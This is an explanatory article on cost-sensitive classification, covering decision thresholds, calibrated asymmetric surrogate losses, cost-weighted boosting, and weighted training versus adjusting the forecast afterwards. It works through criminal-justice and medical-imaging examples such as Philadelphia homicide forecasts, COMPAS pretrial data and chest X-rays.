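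The team instead adjusted the sample sizes by trial and error until the forest made about ten false positives for every false negative. When only the trees that had not used a training case voted on it, the forest made 1,764 false positives and 185 false negatives, a ratio of 9.5. The team also tried ratios between 7 and 12, and the results did not change enough for the officials to object.

The forest performed similarly on 33,190 test cases:

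| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **No homicide charge** | 30,652 | 2,193 |
| **Homicide or attempted homicide charge** | 198 | 147 |

The model flagged 7% of the people, including 43% of those who later faced a charge. Berk and colleagues describe the improvement over the base rate as eightfold and report that officials found it very promising. But in the test table, 147 of the 2,340 flagged people, or 6.3%, faced a charge, which is about six times the base rate.

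Age was the most important predictor, followed by age at first contact with the adult courts and the number of earlier gun convictions. Race contributed little. Removing information about race increased the forecasting error by 2%, which the researchers thought the city might reasonably accept in exchange for greater legitimacy.

For comparison, the team fitted a logistic regression to the training data. It flagged two people, one of them correctly, and missed the other 321 positives. The researchers attributed this to the low base rate and to relationships too complex for the regression to capture. But they had given the forest a cost ratio and left the regression at its default cutoff, a predicted risk of 50%, which few people in this population could be expected to reach.

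### Counting errors is not pricing them

Seed (2010), in *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, objected to both the comparison and the way the team had used the ratio. He pointed out that any method that estimates probabilities, including logistic regression, can take account of costs. With R = 10, the cutoff should be 9.1%. He also argued that making ten times as many false positives as false negatives does not mean that a forecaster has applied a cost ratio of ten to one.

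A cost ratio of R = 10 means that it is worth accepting up to ten additional false positives to avoid one more false negative. The ratio of total false positives to total false negatives depends on the cost ratio, but also on the base rate and on how well the model separates the cases.

The fruit grower's problem shows the difference. Suppose the chance of frost is 35% on 100 nights and 5% on another 1,000, and R is again 10. Under the threshold rule, the grower heats only on the first 100 nights, which should produce 65 false alarms and 50 missed frosts, at a cost of 65 + 500 = 565. That is only 1.3 false alarms per missed frost. To reach a ratio of ten, the grower would also have to heat on 300 of the safer nights, which should produce 350 false alarms and 35 missed frosts in total and raise the cost to 350 + 350 = 700.

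Forecasts with no skill can also achieve the target ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the Philadelphia test data, flagging 9.5% of people at random would produce about 3,122 false positives and 312 false negatives, or ten to one.

Seed therefore compared total costs, using the cost of one false positive as the unit. With the department's ratio, the test table gives these results:

| Rule | False positives | False negatives | Total cost at R = 10 |
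|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2,193 | 198 | 2,193 + 1,980 = 4,173 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 345 | 3,450 |
| Flag 9.5% by lottery | 3,122 | 312 | about 6,240 |

The forest does much better than a lottery but worse than flagging nobody. Seed gives 3,480 for flagging nobody because he counts 348 positive cases. The table has 345 (198 + 147), but the difference does not affect his conclusion.

The ratio at which the forest breaks even follows from the same table. Its total cost is FP + R × FN, where FP and FN are now the numbers of errors. If the department flags nobody, the true positives become false negatives too, and the cost is R × (FN + TP). The two are equal when

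FP = R × TP, or R = FP/TP = 2,193/147 ≈ 14.9.

The number of false negatives doesn't affect the comparison because both rules miss those people. At any cost ratio below about 15 to 1, the department would have been better off without the flags. At 100 to 1, the forest would cut the total cost by about 36%.

The same result appears in the probabilities, where the average risk among the people the forest flagged was 6.3%, below the 9.1% cutoff. In his letter, Seed mistakenly puts the risk among people flagged in the training data at 12%, which would have justified flagging them. The correct figure is 7.2%, from 137 true positives among 1,901 flagged people.

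The forest could still be useful at a ratio of ten. Some of the people it flagged probably had risks well above the average, and a stricter cutoff might have picked out a smaller group worth flagging. It is also unclear whether logistic regression would have done better. Seed wanted the two methods compared at the 9.1% cutoff, after a serious effort to build a good regression model.

### The cost of a flag

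The Royal Statistical Society published Seed's letter in 2010, and all five researchers replied that year in *Authors' response*. Seed describes a false positive as keeping someone in prison unnecessarily, but according to the researchers' original paper, the department wanted to use the forecasts to allocate supervision and services, not to decide whom to imprison. People the forest flagged became eligible for a special unit whose officers had fewer than 20 clients each. The unit offered cognitive behavioral therapy to those who needed it and programs to improve health, literacy and job skills.

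An unneeded place in this unit is much less harmful than an unneeded prison term, which suggests a cost ratio above ten. Seed thought that ten might be too low. But the administrators already had services in mind when they chose that number, so correcting his description does not change the result that, by the department's stated ratio, the flags did more harm than good.

More likely, the stated ratio was a poor guide to what the administrators wanted. They gave it only when pressed, and they welcomed results with 13 false positives for every true positive on the training data. Someone who considers that a good trade must put the cost ratio at 13 or more. The researchers could have asked more directly, for example how many additional people the department would supervise unnecessarily to include one more future killer.

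Berk and colleagues acknowledge that fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders appeared to result in an arrest, so some apparent false positives may have been people who killed and were never caught. If only half of the people who committed or attempted a homicide were charged, and the forest flagged the other half at the same rate, the corrected test table would contain 294 true positives and 2,046 false positives, and the break-even ratio would fall to 7. The forest would then beat flagging nobody even at the department's own ratio. The assumption is rough, partly because the outcome includes attempted murders, but it shows how sensitive Seed's result is to missing charges.

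The effectiveness of the services matters in the other direction. A true positive is valuable only if the department can act on it, and the researchers did not know whether the services would prevent any homicides. Some people committed serious new crimes before officers could help them. Suppose a place in the unit costs 1 and the unit prevents one in ten of the homicides its clients would otherwise commit. If a homicide costs H, the net cost of a false negative is H/10 − 1, because flagging the person prevents a tenth of the expected harm but uses up a place. This reaches the break-even ratio of about 15 only if a homicide is about 160 times as costly as a place in the unit. Many people would accept that valuation, but it is a much stronger claim than ten to one.

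*Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (Kuchibhotla and Berk, 2021) describes a trial in which a large city's probation department randomly assigned 1,559 low-risk people to standard or low-intensity supervision. Under low-intensity supervision, average caseloads rose from about 150 to 400 and office visits fell from 4.5 to 2.4 a year. Rearrest rates over one year were about the same in both groups. The department could therefore save money on people it forecast to be safe, but the trial doesn't show whether closer supervision prevents violence by the most dangerous people.

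A cost ratio chosen for one use may be wrong for another. Philadelphia judges asked for the homicide forecasts to use in bail decisions. A false positive could then mean time in jail, which is much closer to Seed's description, and the administrators' tolerance of unneeded services would no longer be relevant.

### Both rules in later work

Geoffrey Barnes, one of the five researchers, later developed new forecasting models for the department with Jordan Hyatt. In an article from the US Office of Justice Programs, Hyatt explained that to set the cost ratio, they had to determine how much worse it would be to put someone in a lower-risk category who then committed a serious crime than to supervise a low-risk person intensely. This is the right comparison for the threshold formula because it weighs the harm from each error, not the number of errors.

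Berk and his co-authors continued to use both error counts and thresholds, sometimes in the same paper. In the 2014 study of missed court appearances, where a false positive was twice as bad as a false negative, they used the correct cutoff of 67% for logistic regression. For the competing model, a more flexible regression based on similarities between defendants, they gave extra weight to people who had appeared in court and then looked for a version that made about two false negatives for every false positive. They rejected versions that forecast more accurately but had the wrong ratio of errors because, they argued, these did not reflect the officials' preferences.

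Applying the study's own costs to its results on 500 test cases favors the model it rejected:

| Rule | False positives | False negatives | Total cost (2 × FP + FN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 67% cutoff | 2 | 192 | 196 |
| Flexible regression | 57 | 141 | 255 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | about 200 | about 200 |

The researchers called the flexible model a dramatic improvement because it identified 31% of the people who missed court, against 3% for logistic regression. But of the 124 people it flagged, 67 (54%) missed court, well below the 67% that the costs require. The logistic regression flagged almost nobody because it found few people whose risk was high enough. The flexible model may still have ranked defendants better. The researchers could have tested this by applying a suitable cutoff to its probabilities.

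Matching error counts doesn't always produce such poor results. Kuchibhotla and Berk forecast whether people on probation would have no arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or an arrest for a violent one. For illustration, they supposed stakeholders thought it five times as bad to forecast no arrest for someone later arrested for a violent crime as to make the reverse error. They set a two-to-one ratio for confusing violent with nonviolent arrests, and for confusing nonviolent arrests with no arrest. They weighted the training data until the error counts roughly matched these targets. For the five-to-one target, they divided 3,753 false alarms by 682 misses and called the result, 5.5, an "empirical cost ratio".

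If each forecast that was too serious costs 1, their model's errors on 51,277 test cases cost about 26,900. Forecasting a nonviolent arrest for everyone, which is the best single forecast, would cost about 39,400. The model therefore reduced costs by about a third, although the ratio of 5.5 is not evidence of that reduction. There was more to gain from forecasting arrests in these data than from forecasting homicide charges in Philadelphia because arrests were much more common, with 41% of people arrested during the two years.

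The claim about logistic regression also reappears in Berk's 2021 review, *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*. Berk writes that one advantage of machine learning is that it can incorporate unequal error costs, while regression models treat the two errors as equally costly. That is true of a regression with a 50% cutoff, but the 2014 court study had already shown how to change the cutoff.

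## Training a classifier on an asymmetric loss

An analyst can make a regression account for one kind of error being worse than the other by moving the cutoff, or by building the difference into the loss that the regression minimizes during training. The second method also works for boosting, support vector machines and neural networks.

The most direct approach would be to look for the rule whose errors on the training data cost the least. Write y = 1 if the event happened and y = −1 if it didn't. Suppose the model computes a score f(x) from a case's features x and forecasts the event when the score is above zero. The forecast is then right when y and f(x) have the same sign. As before, a is the net cost of a false positive and b the net cost of a false negative. Give each case a weight w, equal to b if the event happened and a if it didn't. The aim is to minimize the average over the training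 cases of

w × 1[y f(x) ≤ 0],

where the last factor is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one.

The total loss is a step function of the classifier's coefficients, which makes it hard to find the coefficients that minimize it. Suppose the fruit grower's score is a weighted sum of temperature and humidity. A slight change in the humidity coefficient usually leaves every forecast as it was, so the total loss stays the same until one night's score crosses zero, when it jumps by 1 or 10. Most training algorithms look for a small change that lowers the loss, so they can't make progress where the loss is flat.

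The alternative is to check every possible rule. Suppose 100 nights are plotted by temperature and humidity, and no three points lie on a line. A straight line can sort them into "heat" and "don't heat" in 9,902 ways, and a computer can try them all in a moment. With 20 readings a night instead of two, there are about 10²¹ ways. The general problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

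Econometricians have studied direct estimators like this since 1975, when Charles Manski proposed choosing the linear rule that classifies the most cases correctly. Elliott and Lieli extended the idea to unequal payoffs in 2013, as Chu, Lee and Ullah (2024) recount in *Asymmetric AdaBoost for Maximum Score Estimation of High-dimensional Binary Choice Regression Models*. Elliott and Lieli justified the approach by noting that if an analyst ignores the payoffs when fitting a probability model, errors in the model that standard tests hardly detect can lead to very poor decisions.

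### Replacing the step with a curve

A *surrogate loss* is a smooth or convex loss that the analyst minimizes in place of the error cost. Three are common, and each takes the cost weight w as a multiplier:

| Surrogate | Loss on one case | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | w × log(1 + e^(−y f(x))) | Logistic regression, gradient boosting |
| Hinge | w × max(0, 1 − y f(x)) | Support vector machines |
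| Exponential | w × e^(−y f(x)) | AdaBoost |

All three are convex in the score, so they have no flat stretches above the minimum where a search could get stuck. They also penalize some correct forecasts. The hinge loss, for instance, is zero only when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1.

To see whether a surrogate leads to the right forecasts, consider one case in which the event has probability p. With the weighted logistic loss, the expected loss of giving it a score f is

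p × b × log(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − p) × a × log(1 + e^f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

p × b / (1 + e^f) = (1 − p) × a × e^f / (1 + e^f),

and therefore

f* = log[ (b × p) / (a × (1 − p)) ].

The logarithm is positive when b × p exceeds a × (1 − p), or equivalently when p > a / (a + b). The best score is therefore positive exactly when the probability exceeds the decision threshold.

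The same calculation for the exponential loss gives half of this score. The hinge loss behaves differently, because its best score is 1 for every case above the threshold and −1 for every case below it. These are the best scores for the three people from the earlier example, with R = 10 and a threshold of 9.1%:

| Risk | Logistic | Exponential | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.64 | −0.32 | −1 |
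| 12% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 60% | 2.71 | 1.35 | 1 |

The signs agree in every row. The hinge scores are the same for a risk of 12% and a risk of 60%, and the logistic scores no longer translate directly into probabilities. A later section covers how asymmetric training affects probabilities.

### Scott's condition for consistency

A surrogate loss is *consistent* for an error cost if minimizing the surrogate also minimizes the cost as the data grow. *Calibrated asymmetric surrogate losses* (Scott, 2012) established exactly when this holds for unequal costs. Researchers had already been adapting support vector machines and boosting to such costs by inserting scaling factors into the loss. Scott objected that they usually set these factors by rule of thumb or tuning, without asking which cost the modified loss was consistent for.

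Scott scales the costs to add up to 1, so that a false positive costs α and a false negative costs 1 − α. The decision threshold is then simply α. For the grower, α is 1/11. Write L₁(t) for the surrogate loss of a score t when the event happens and L₋₁(t) for the loss when it doesn't. A case with probability p has the expected surrogate loss

C(p, t) = p × L₁(t) + (1 − p) × L₋₁(t).

H(p) is the lowest value of C among scores on the wrong side of zero, minus the lowest value that any score can achieve. The wrong side means zero or below if p is greater than α, and zero or above if p is less than α. Scott requires H(p) to be greater than zero for every p other than α, so that a score on the wrong side always produces more surrogate loss than necessary. He calls a loss that meets this condition "α-classification calibrated", which has nothing to do with whether predicted probabilities match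 frequencies.

The unweighted logistic loss fails the condition when R = 10. At p = 12%, its best score is log(0.12/0.88), or −1.99. The score is negative even though the grower should light the heaters, so H(12%) is zero. With more data, the model would only become more certain to leave the heaters off.

Scott's main theorem relates the two kinds of risk. Let R_α(f) be the expected error cost of the scores f and R_L(f) their expected surrogate loss, and let an asterisk mark the lowest achievable value of each. Then for every population,

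ψ(R_α(f) − R_α*) ≤ R_L(f) − R_L*.

ψ depends on the surrogate and on α, starts at zero, and never decreases. If Scott's condition holds, ψ rises from the start, so as the excess surrogate loss on the right-hand side goes to zero, the excess error cost does too. If the condition fails, ψ is flat near zero, and a model can reach the minimum surrogate loss while still making avoidable errors.

For the weighted hinge loss, the lowest possible expected loss is twice the smaller of p(1 − α) and (1 − p)α. If the score is on the wrong side, the lowest expected loss is the sum of the two terms, reached at a score of zero. The difference is H(p) = |p − α|. This is also the expected cost added by putting a case on the wrong side, so ψ(ε) = ε. If a model's weighted hinge risk is within 0.01 of the minimum, its expected error cost is too. Errors on cases close to the threshold add little to that cost.

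The theorem compares a model with the best of all possible functions, so it is most useful for flexible models trained on plenty of data. A linear model may be unable to get near the minimum surrogate loss, and then the bound guarantees little. Weighting can also fail in finite samples, as the next section explains.

Scott applied his theory to *uneven-margin losses*, which take an ordinary surrogate φ and change it in two ways for negative cases:

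φ(t) if the event happens, and β × φ(−γ × t) if it doesn't.

The factor β scales the loss up or down, like a class weight. The factor γ stretches or compresses it along the score axis. With the hinge loss and γ = 0.5, for example, a negative case has zero loss only if its score is −2 or lower, instead of −1.

Changing γ changes the cost ratio. For a convex φ with a downward slope at zero, the best score changes sign where p equals (1 − p) × β × γ. The loss is therefore consistent for a cost ratio of R only if β × γ = 1/R. Suppose the grower sets β to 0.1, the right value for R = 10 when γ is 1, and then finds that γ = 2 gives better results on some standard metric. The product is now 0.2, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 5 and a threshold of 16.7%. To keep the original ratio, the grower would have to lower β to 0.05.

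### Weighted losses and the plain error rate

*Balancing the Scales* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proves that cost-weighted losses are not consistent for the plain error rate, which counts every error as 1. This does not contradict Scott's result, which concerns the expected cost of the errors.

The example of the person with a 12% risk shows why both results are correct. With R = 10, the weighted logistic loss gives this person a positive score, and forecasting the event has the lower expected loss even though that forecast has an 88% chance of being wrong. Minimizing the error rate would require a negative score. No training loss can minimize both the expected loss and the error rate unless R = 1.

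The inconsistency matters to analysts who weight a class only because it is rare and then judge the model by its accuracy. In the sorting office, for example, inverse-frequency weights would move the threshold from 50% to 1%. Cortes and colleagues object to resampling for the same reason. They want a method that accounts properly for rare classes during training but is still designed to minimize the error rate.

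Their proposal, IMMAX (Imbalanced Margin Maximization), requires different *confidence margins* in the two classes. It starts from a loss that depends on u = y f(x), which is positive when the forecast is right:

Φ(u) = min(1, max(0, 1 − u/ρ)).

The loss is 1 for any wrong forecast. For a right forecast, it falls linearly from 1 as the score moves away from zero, reaching 0 at a distance of ρ and staying there. Events and negative cases have separate margins, ρ₊ and ρ₋. Changing a margin changes the range of scores over which the loss falls but not its maximum, so the loss for an error in either class never exceeds 1. If the probability of an event is 12%, a large negative score has an expected loss of 0.12 and a large positive score has an expected loss of 0.88, whatever the margins. The loss is therefore consistent for the error rate.

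The margins matter in finite samples. Cortes and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error rate that consists of the average margin loss on the training data, a term for the complexity of the model, and a small allowance for chance. For m₊ events and m₋ negative cases out of m, the complexity term is proportional to

(1/m) × √(m₊/ρ₊² + m₋/ρ₋²).

Wider margins reduce this term but make it harder to keep the training loss low. In a data set with 100 events and 9,900 negative cases, the term is 0.020 when both margins are 0.5. Doubling the margin for the negative cases halves the term, which stays almost the same if only the events' margin is doubled. The best margins depend on the size of each class and how easily the model can separate the two.

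The clipped loss is not convex, so in practice IMMAX minimizes a convex loss that lies above it, such as the logistic or hinge loss with each score divided by its class's margin. This brings back the problem with γ, because Scott's condition now gives a threshold of ρ₊ / (ρ₊ + ρ₋), which is 50% only if the margins are equal. If the margin for events is half as wide as the margin for negative cases, the threshold is one third. The consistency proof for the clipped loss therefore doesn't apply to the convex loss with unequal margins, although choosing the margins by their error rate on validation data would avoid combinations that do badly.

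### Boosting with unequal costs

Scott's theory identifies suitable losses but doesn't specify how to minimize them. *AdaBoost*, a well-known algorithm, minimizes the exponential loss by combining many weak rules into a weighted vote. Each rule may be as simple as a cutoff on one variable. After each round, the algorithm gives more weight to the cases that the latest rule got wrong. Chu and colleagues adapted it to unequal costs by changing the starting weights, which are normally equal. They gave each event a starting weight of τ and each negative case 1 − τ, which puts the decision threshold at 1 − τ.

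Suppose the grower has records of 110 nights, ten of them frosty, and R is 10. Each frosty night starts with ten times the weight of a frost-free one, so the two classes have equal total weight, 100 units each. The first weak rule might be to heat whenever the evening temperature is below 4°C. If it misses two frosty nights and raises 30 false alarms, its weighted error is (2 × 10 + 30)/200, or 25%. Its vote in the final forecast is

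½ × log[(1 − 0.25)/0.25] = 0.55.

The algorithm then multiplies the weight of each misclassified night by e^0.55, about 1.73, and divides the other weights by the same number. A missed frost now has a weight of 17.3 and a false alarm 1.73. The misclassified nights now make up half the total weight, so the next rule has to do well on them. The unequal penalties are set only in the starting weights, but they still affect every later round because the algorithm only multiplies and divides those weights.

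Chu and colleagues prove that the expected misclassification loss approaches its lowest possible value as the amount of data grows, provided the analyst stops the algorithm early enough. For data with many variables, they also give a version of the algorithm that picks one variable in each round.

In simulations with 100 variables, boosting was compared with logistic regression that used a penalty to drop unhelpful variables and a cutoff suited to the costs. Logistic regression did better when the true relationship was linear, as it assumes. When the relationship was cubic and there were 1,000 training cases, boosting did better at every cost ratio. With a milder departure from linearity and the same number of training cases, boosting also had lower losses, except at the most unequal cost ratios, where there are few relevant cases.

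They then forecast US recessions three months ahead, using 399 predictors and data from 1964 to 2011. Boosting had lower losses than logistic regression in almost all comparisons. The regression was at some disadvantage because many training windows contained too few recessions to choose its penalty by cross-validation, the usual method. A more basic problem is that the two methods differ in flexibility as well as in how they use the costs. Ordinary AdaBoost with an adjusted cutoff would have been a better comparison for judging whether asymmetric training helped.

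### Costs that differ from case to case

The weighted losses above give every event the same weight, but costs can depend on the case, as in Elkan's card-payment example. Suppose a lender earns 5% on a loan that is repaid and loses 60% of a loan that isn't, and that each loan it grants requires $100 of paperwork. The event is default, and forecasting it means refusing the loan:

| Loan | Net cost of refusing a good borrower | Net cost of approving a bad one | Threshold |
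|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $150 | $3,100 | 4.6% |
| $50,000 | $2,400 | $30,100 | 7.4% |

The lender should be stricter about the small loan because the paperwork takes up much of the profit. Below $2,000 the paperwork costs more than the interest earns, so the lender should refuse without a forecast and leave these loans out of the training data. Without the paperwork, the costs of both errors would be proportional to the size of the loan, and the threshold would be 7.7% for every applicant. A $50,000 loan would still have ten times the weight of a $5,000 one in training. This would make no difference to an ideal model, but a simple model can't fit every applicant well, and the weights would make it fit the large loans more closely.

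*Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, by Andrii Babii, Xi Chen, Eric Ghysels and Rohit Kumar, gives a general method for such problems. The decision-maker supplies four losses for each kind of case, one for every combination of forecast and outcome. These are the four entries of the cost matrix, except that each may now depend on x. They determine the net costs a(x) and b(x), and from these the analyst calculates a weight for every training case:

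ω(y, x) = y × A(x) + B(x), where A(x) = b(x) − a(x) and B(x) = b(x) + a(x).

For a $5,000 loan, A is $2,950 and B is $3,250. A default therefore has a weight of 6,200 and a repaid loan a weight of 300. Both are twice the net cost of the corresponding error, and the doubling has no effect on the result. The analyst then runs a standard algorithm with these weights and forecasts the event when the score is positive. Babii and colleagues prove that the ideal score is positive exactly when the probability of the event exceeds the case's own threshold,

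c(x) = a(x) / (a(x) + b(x)).

Scott's earlier work also covered costs that vary by case, but its bounds involved constants that nobody could calculate. The newer theorem also leaves some constants unspecified, but it adds rates that show how quickly the excess cost falls as the model improves or the data grow.

The theorem assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population, and that the surrogate is convex, grows as the forecast gets worse and doesn't rise too steeply. It also limits the number of close calls. The share of cases whose probability lies within a distance u of their threshold must be no more than a constant times u^m. A large m means that few cases are near their thresholds, while m = 0 imposes no limit. Under these assumptions,

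excess error cost ≤ constant × (excess surrogate loss)^s.

The exponent s is 1 for the hinge loss and (m + 1)/(m + 2) for the logistic and exponential losses. The second value is one half when m = 0, which places no limit on close calls, and approaches 1 as close calls become very rare. If the excess logistic loss is 0.01, the bound on the excess cost is proportional to 0.1 when m = 0 and to 0.016 when m = 8.

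The guarantee depends on the method. For weighted logistic regression, the bound has two parts. The first falls as the number of cases grows relative to the number of variables. The second reflects the gap between the best linear rule and the best rule of any kind, which more data won't reduce. A penalty that drops unhelpful variables shrinks the first part. With 789 variables of which 20 matter, the effective number of variables falls to about 20 × log(789), or 133. For boosting, the theorem guarantees a low error cost if the analyst achieves a low weighted logistic loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the analyst will achieve it.

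For neural networks, Babii and colleagues feed c(x) directly into the last layer, bypassing the hidden layers. They prove that the excess cost then falls with more data almost as fast as any method could make it fall in the symmetric case. The speed still depends heavily on the number of variables. If m is 1 and the true probability is a moderately smooth function, halving the bound on the excess cost takes roughly four times as much data with two variables and 16 times as much with ten.

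The best method depends on the data set. One simulation used 1,000 cases, 15 variables besides group membership, and equal penalties for both types of error. When the relationship was curved, boosting misclassified 22% of cases, a deep network 27%, logistic regression 35% and a shallow network 36%. When it was linear, logistic regression was best, at 12%, and the deep network was worst, at 17%.

### Pretrial detention

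Babii and colleagues applied their method to decisions about whom to detain before trial. They used records that the news organization ProPublica had compiled on 8,227 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to study COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Half the defendants were African American, and 33% of all defendants reoffended within two years of release. ProPublica had found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged African Americans about twice as often as others, even though the score did not use race.

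A false positive here means detaining someone who would not have reoffended, and a false negative means releasing someone who then reoffends. The researchers trained a penalized logistic regression and a boosting model on 789 variables covering charges, criminal history and demographics. They varied the loss weight on false positives for African American defendants from 0.5 to 2.5 and found that this could bring the two groups' false positive rates together.

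If every other error has a loss of 1, raising the loss for wrongly detaining an African American defendant from 1 to 2 raises the risk threshold for detaining that group from 50% to 67%. Of two defendants with a 60% risk of reoffending, the court would then release the African American one and detain the other. The false negative rate for African American defendants would also rise, because more of those who go on to reoffend would be released. People who think a 60% risk should have the same consequences for everybody will object to this change, but those who think innocent people in both groups should face the same chance of detention will object to keeping the losses equal.

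Babii and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Alexandra Chouldechova that when groups reoffend at different rates, a forecast cannot meet all the common standards of fairness at once. Any choice of costs will then violate at least one of them. Babii and colleagues consider it an advantage of their method that this choice is visible in the loss function, where others can dispute it.

The overall ratio of the false-negative penalty to the false-positive penalty is just as contentious as the difference between groups. The researchers tried penalties of up to 10 for a false negative, with a false positive at 1. At a ratio of 2, the threshold is one third, which is about the average risk in these data, so a court would detain roughly everyone with above-average risk. At a ratio of 10, it would release only people whose risk is below 9.1%. The data also measure reoffending over two years, which is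 longer than many defendants wait for trial, so pretrial detention could not have prevented some of these crimes.

Raising the penalty for a false negative lowers the threshold, so the court releases fewer people who would reoffend but detains more who would not. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight policymakers give to each wrongful detention.

Some costs of pretrial detention have no market price. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, lists five kinds of cost: loss of freedom, wrongful conviction, later consequences for the defendant, effects on other people, and the expense of running jails. Loss of freedom includes lost earnings, psychological harm, and the risk of injury or death in custody. Yang leaves open how much of this a cost-benefit analysis should count.

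Even costs that are easy to measure can lead to uncomfortable results. Suppose releasing someone who reoffends costs $30,000, and wrongly detaining someone costs $10,000 plus the wages they lose. The detention threshold for an unemployed defendant is then 10,000/40,000, or 25%. For a defendant who would lose $8,000 in wages, it is 18,000/48,000, or 37.5%. If both have a 30% risk of reoffending, the court would minimize expected cost by jailing the unemployed defendant and releasing the other. Policymakers could avoid this by leaving wages out or by using the average wage for everyone, and the theorem would hold in either case.

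## Weighting the training loss or adjusting the forecast afterwards

*Weighted training*, covered in the previous section, builds the error penalties into the loss. *Adjustment afterwards* trains the model with an ordinary loss, then uses the penalties to adjust its output.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both methods lead to the same decisions, because cost-weighted losses are consistent. Suppose the fruit grower has records of 200 nights with identical evening readings, 24 of them frosty, and R is 10. Ordinary training estimates the risk at 24/200, or 12%, which is above the threshold of 9.1%. Weighted training counts the 24 frosty nights as 240 and estimates 240/(240 + 176), or 57.7%, which is above its threshold of 50%, so the grower lights the heaters in both cases.

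This agreement depends on estimating the risk for these 200 nights separately from all others. Most models share coefficients, branches or layers among cases, so weighting one night also changes the forecasts for others. The two methods can then give different results, and either may be better.

### X-rays, cats and maple trees

Strong evidence for adjusting the forecast afterwards comes from economics. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard sets of small photographs in ten and 100 classes. They trained a 121-layer neural network on 70% of 91,324 X-rays, each labeled with one disease or "no finding". For the photographs, they fine-tuned a transformer that others had already trained on a much larger image collection.

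In each test, they made one class 99 times as important as any other. With weighted training, the loss on an image was −w log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. In the pneumonia test, w was 99 times as large for pneumonia images as for the rest. They scaled the weights so that the initial loss was the same as in ordinary training.

For adjustment afterwards, they trained without weights, multiplied the finished network's probability of pneumonia by 99, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. An image with a 2% chance of pneumonia then gets 1.98/(1.98 + 0.98), or 67%. They scored both methods by the weighted loss, which only weighted training had minimized directly. These are the averages over five training runs:

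| Class with the extra weight | Share of training images | Loss with weighted training | Loss with adjustment afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung) | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
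| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

In the pneumonia test, adjusting the forecast afterwards gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in every run and at every epoch (one pass through the training data). In every test except infiltration, the worst run with adjustment beat the best run of weighted training. Without the adjustment, however, the unweighted network for pneumonia did worse than the weighted one.

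The labels themselves improved less. Autor and colleagues found that weighted accuracy rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and from 0.988 to 0.989 for cats, and did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. A hospital that acts only on the label would therefore gain less than one would expect from the weighted loss.

### Choosing a class and learning to tell classes apart

Autor and colleagues explain their result by dividing a classifier's task into learning how likely each class is for a given image and choosing an output based on those probabilities. Weighting the loss leads the classifier to the right choice, but it also changes how much the training loss falls when the classifier gets better at telling images apart. The economists call this reduction the incentive to learn.

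Take two classes, with a weight of w on events and 1 − w on negative cases. If the model has learned that a case has probability q, its best output is

P = wq / [wq + (1 − w)(1 − q)].

With w = 0.99, the best output is 99% when q is 50%, and still 92% when q is 10%. The expected loss at the best output changes with q at the rate

−w log P + (1 − w) log(1 − P).

With equal weights, this slope is 1.10 at q = 10% and −1.10 at q = 90%. With 99-to-1 weights, it is 0.06 and −0.07. The heavily weighted loss is almost flat over most of the range, so the network can reduce it only slightly by refining its probabilities. Autor and colleagues argue that multiplying both weights by a constant would not solve this, because an engineer would normally offset the change by having the algorithm take smaller steps.

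But the size of the slope doesn't measure the benefit of telling cases apart. When a model splits a group into a riskier half and a safer half, the group's average risk stays the same, so the benefit depends on how much the slope changes between the two. The formula gives these reductions in average loss for two such splits:

| What the model learns | Reduction with equal weights | Reduction with 99-to-1 weights |
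|---|---|---|
| A group at 50% is half at 10% and half at 90% | 0.184 | 0.0086 |
| A group at 1% is half at 0.2% and half at 1.8% | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |

The weights remove 95% of the benefit from the first split and leave the second almost unchanged. At a cost ratio of 99, the decision threshold is 1%, so only the second split affects decisions. Weighting therefore mainly weakens the incentive to learn distinctions the user doesn't need. The economists' argument could still hold if a network learns to recognize faint pneumonia partly by studying obvious cases, but their experiments don't test this. They acknowledge that weights strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities, and that weighting might therefore work best when the first stages of learning are very easy.

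Two applications are also a narrow basis for a general rule, especially since both use images, large pretrained networks, more than two classes and very unequal weights. Three of the four economists had earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found effects that were statistically significant but economically small. They suggest that the harm from weighting grows with the number of classes. The five runs show that the result does not depend on randomness in training, but they are weaker evidence of how it would vary with new patients. If pneumonia is as rare in the test images as in the training images, the test set contains only about 55 cases.

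### Noise from heavy weights

A simpler possible explanation is that heavy weights make estimates noisier. Suppose n independent observations are equally noisy, each with variance σ². Their weighted average has variance σ² × Σw²/(Σw)², while a plain average of m observations has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision:

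n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

For the grower with 110 nights, ten of them frosty, and R = 10, the weights add up to 200 and their squares to 1,100. The effective sample size is 40,000/1,100, or 36 nights. The same formula gives much larger losses for rarer events and heavier weights:

| Training data | Weight on the event | Cases | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost records | 10 | 110 | 36 |
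| 100 events in 10,000 cases | 99 | 10,000 | 396 |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 99 | about 63,900 | about 3,500 |
| Maple trees in CIFAR-100 | 99 | 50,000 | about 2,000 |

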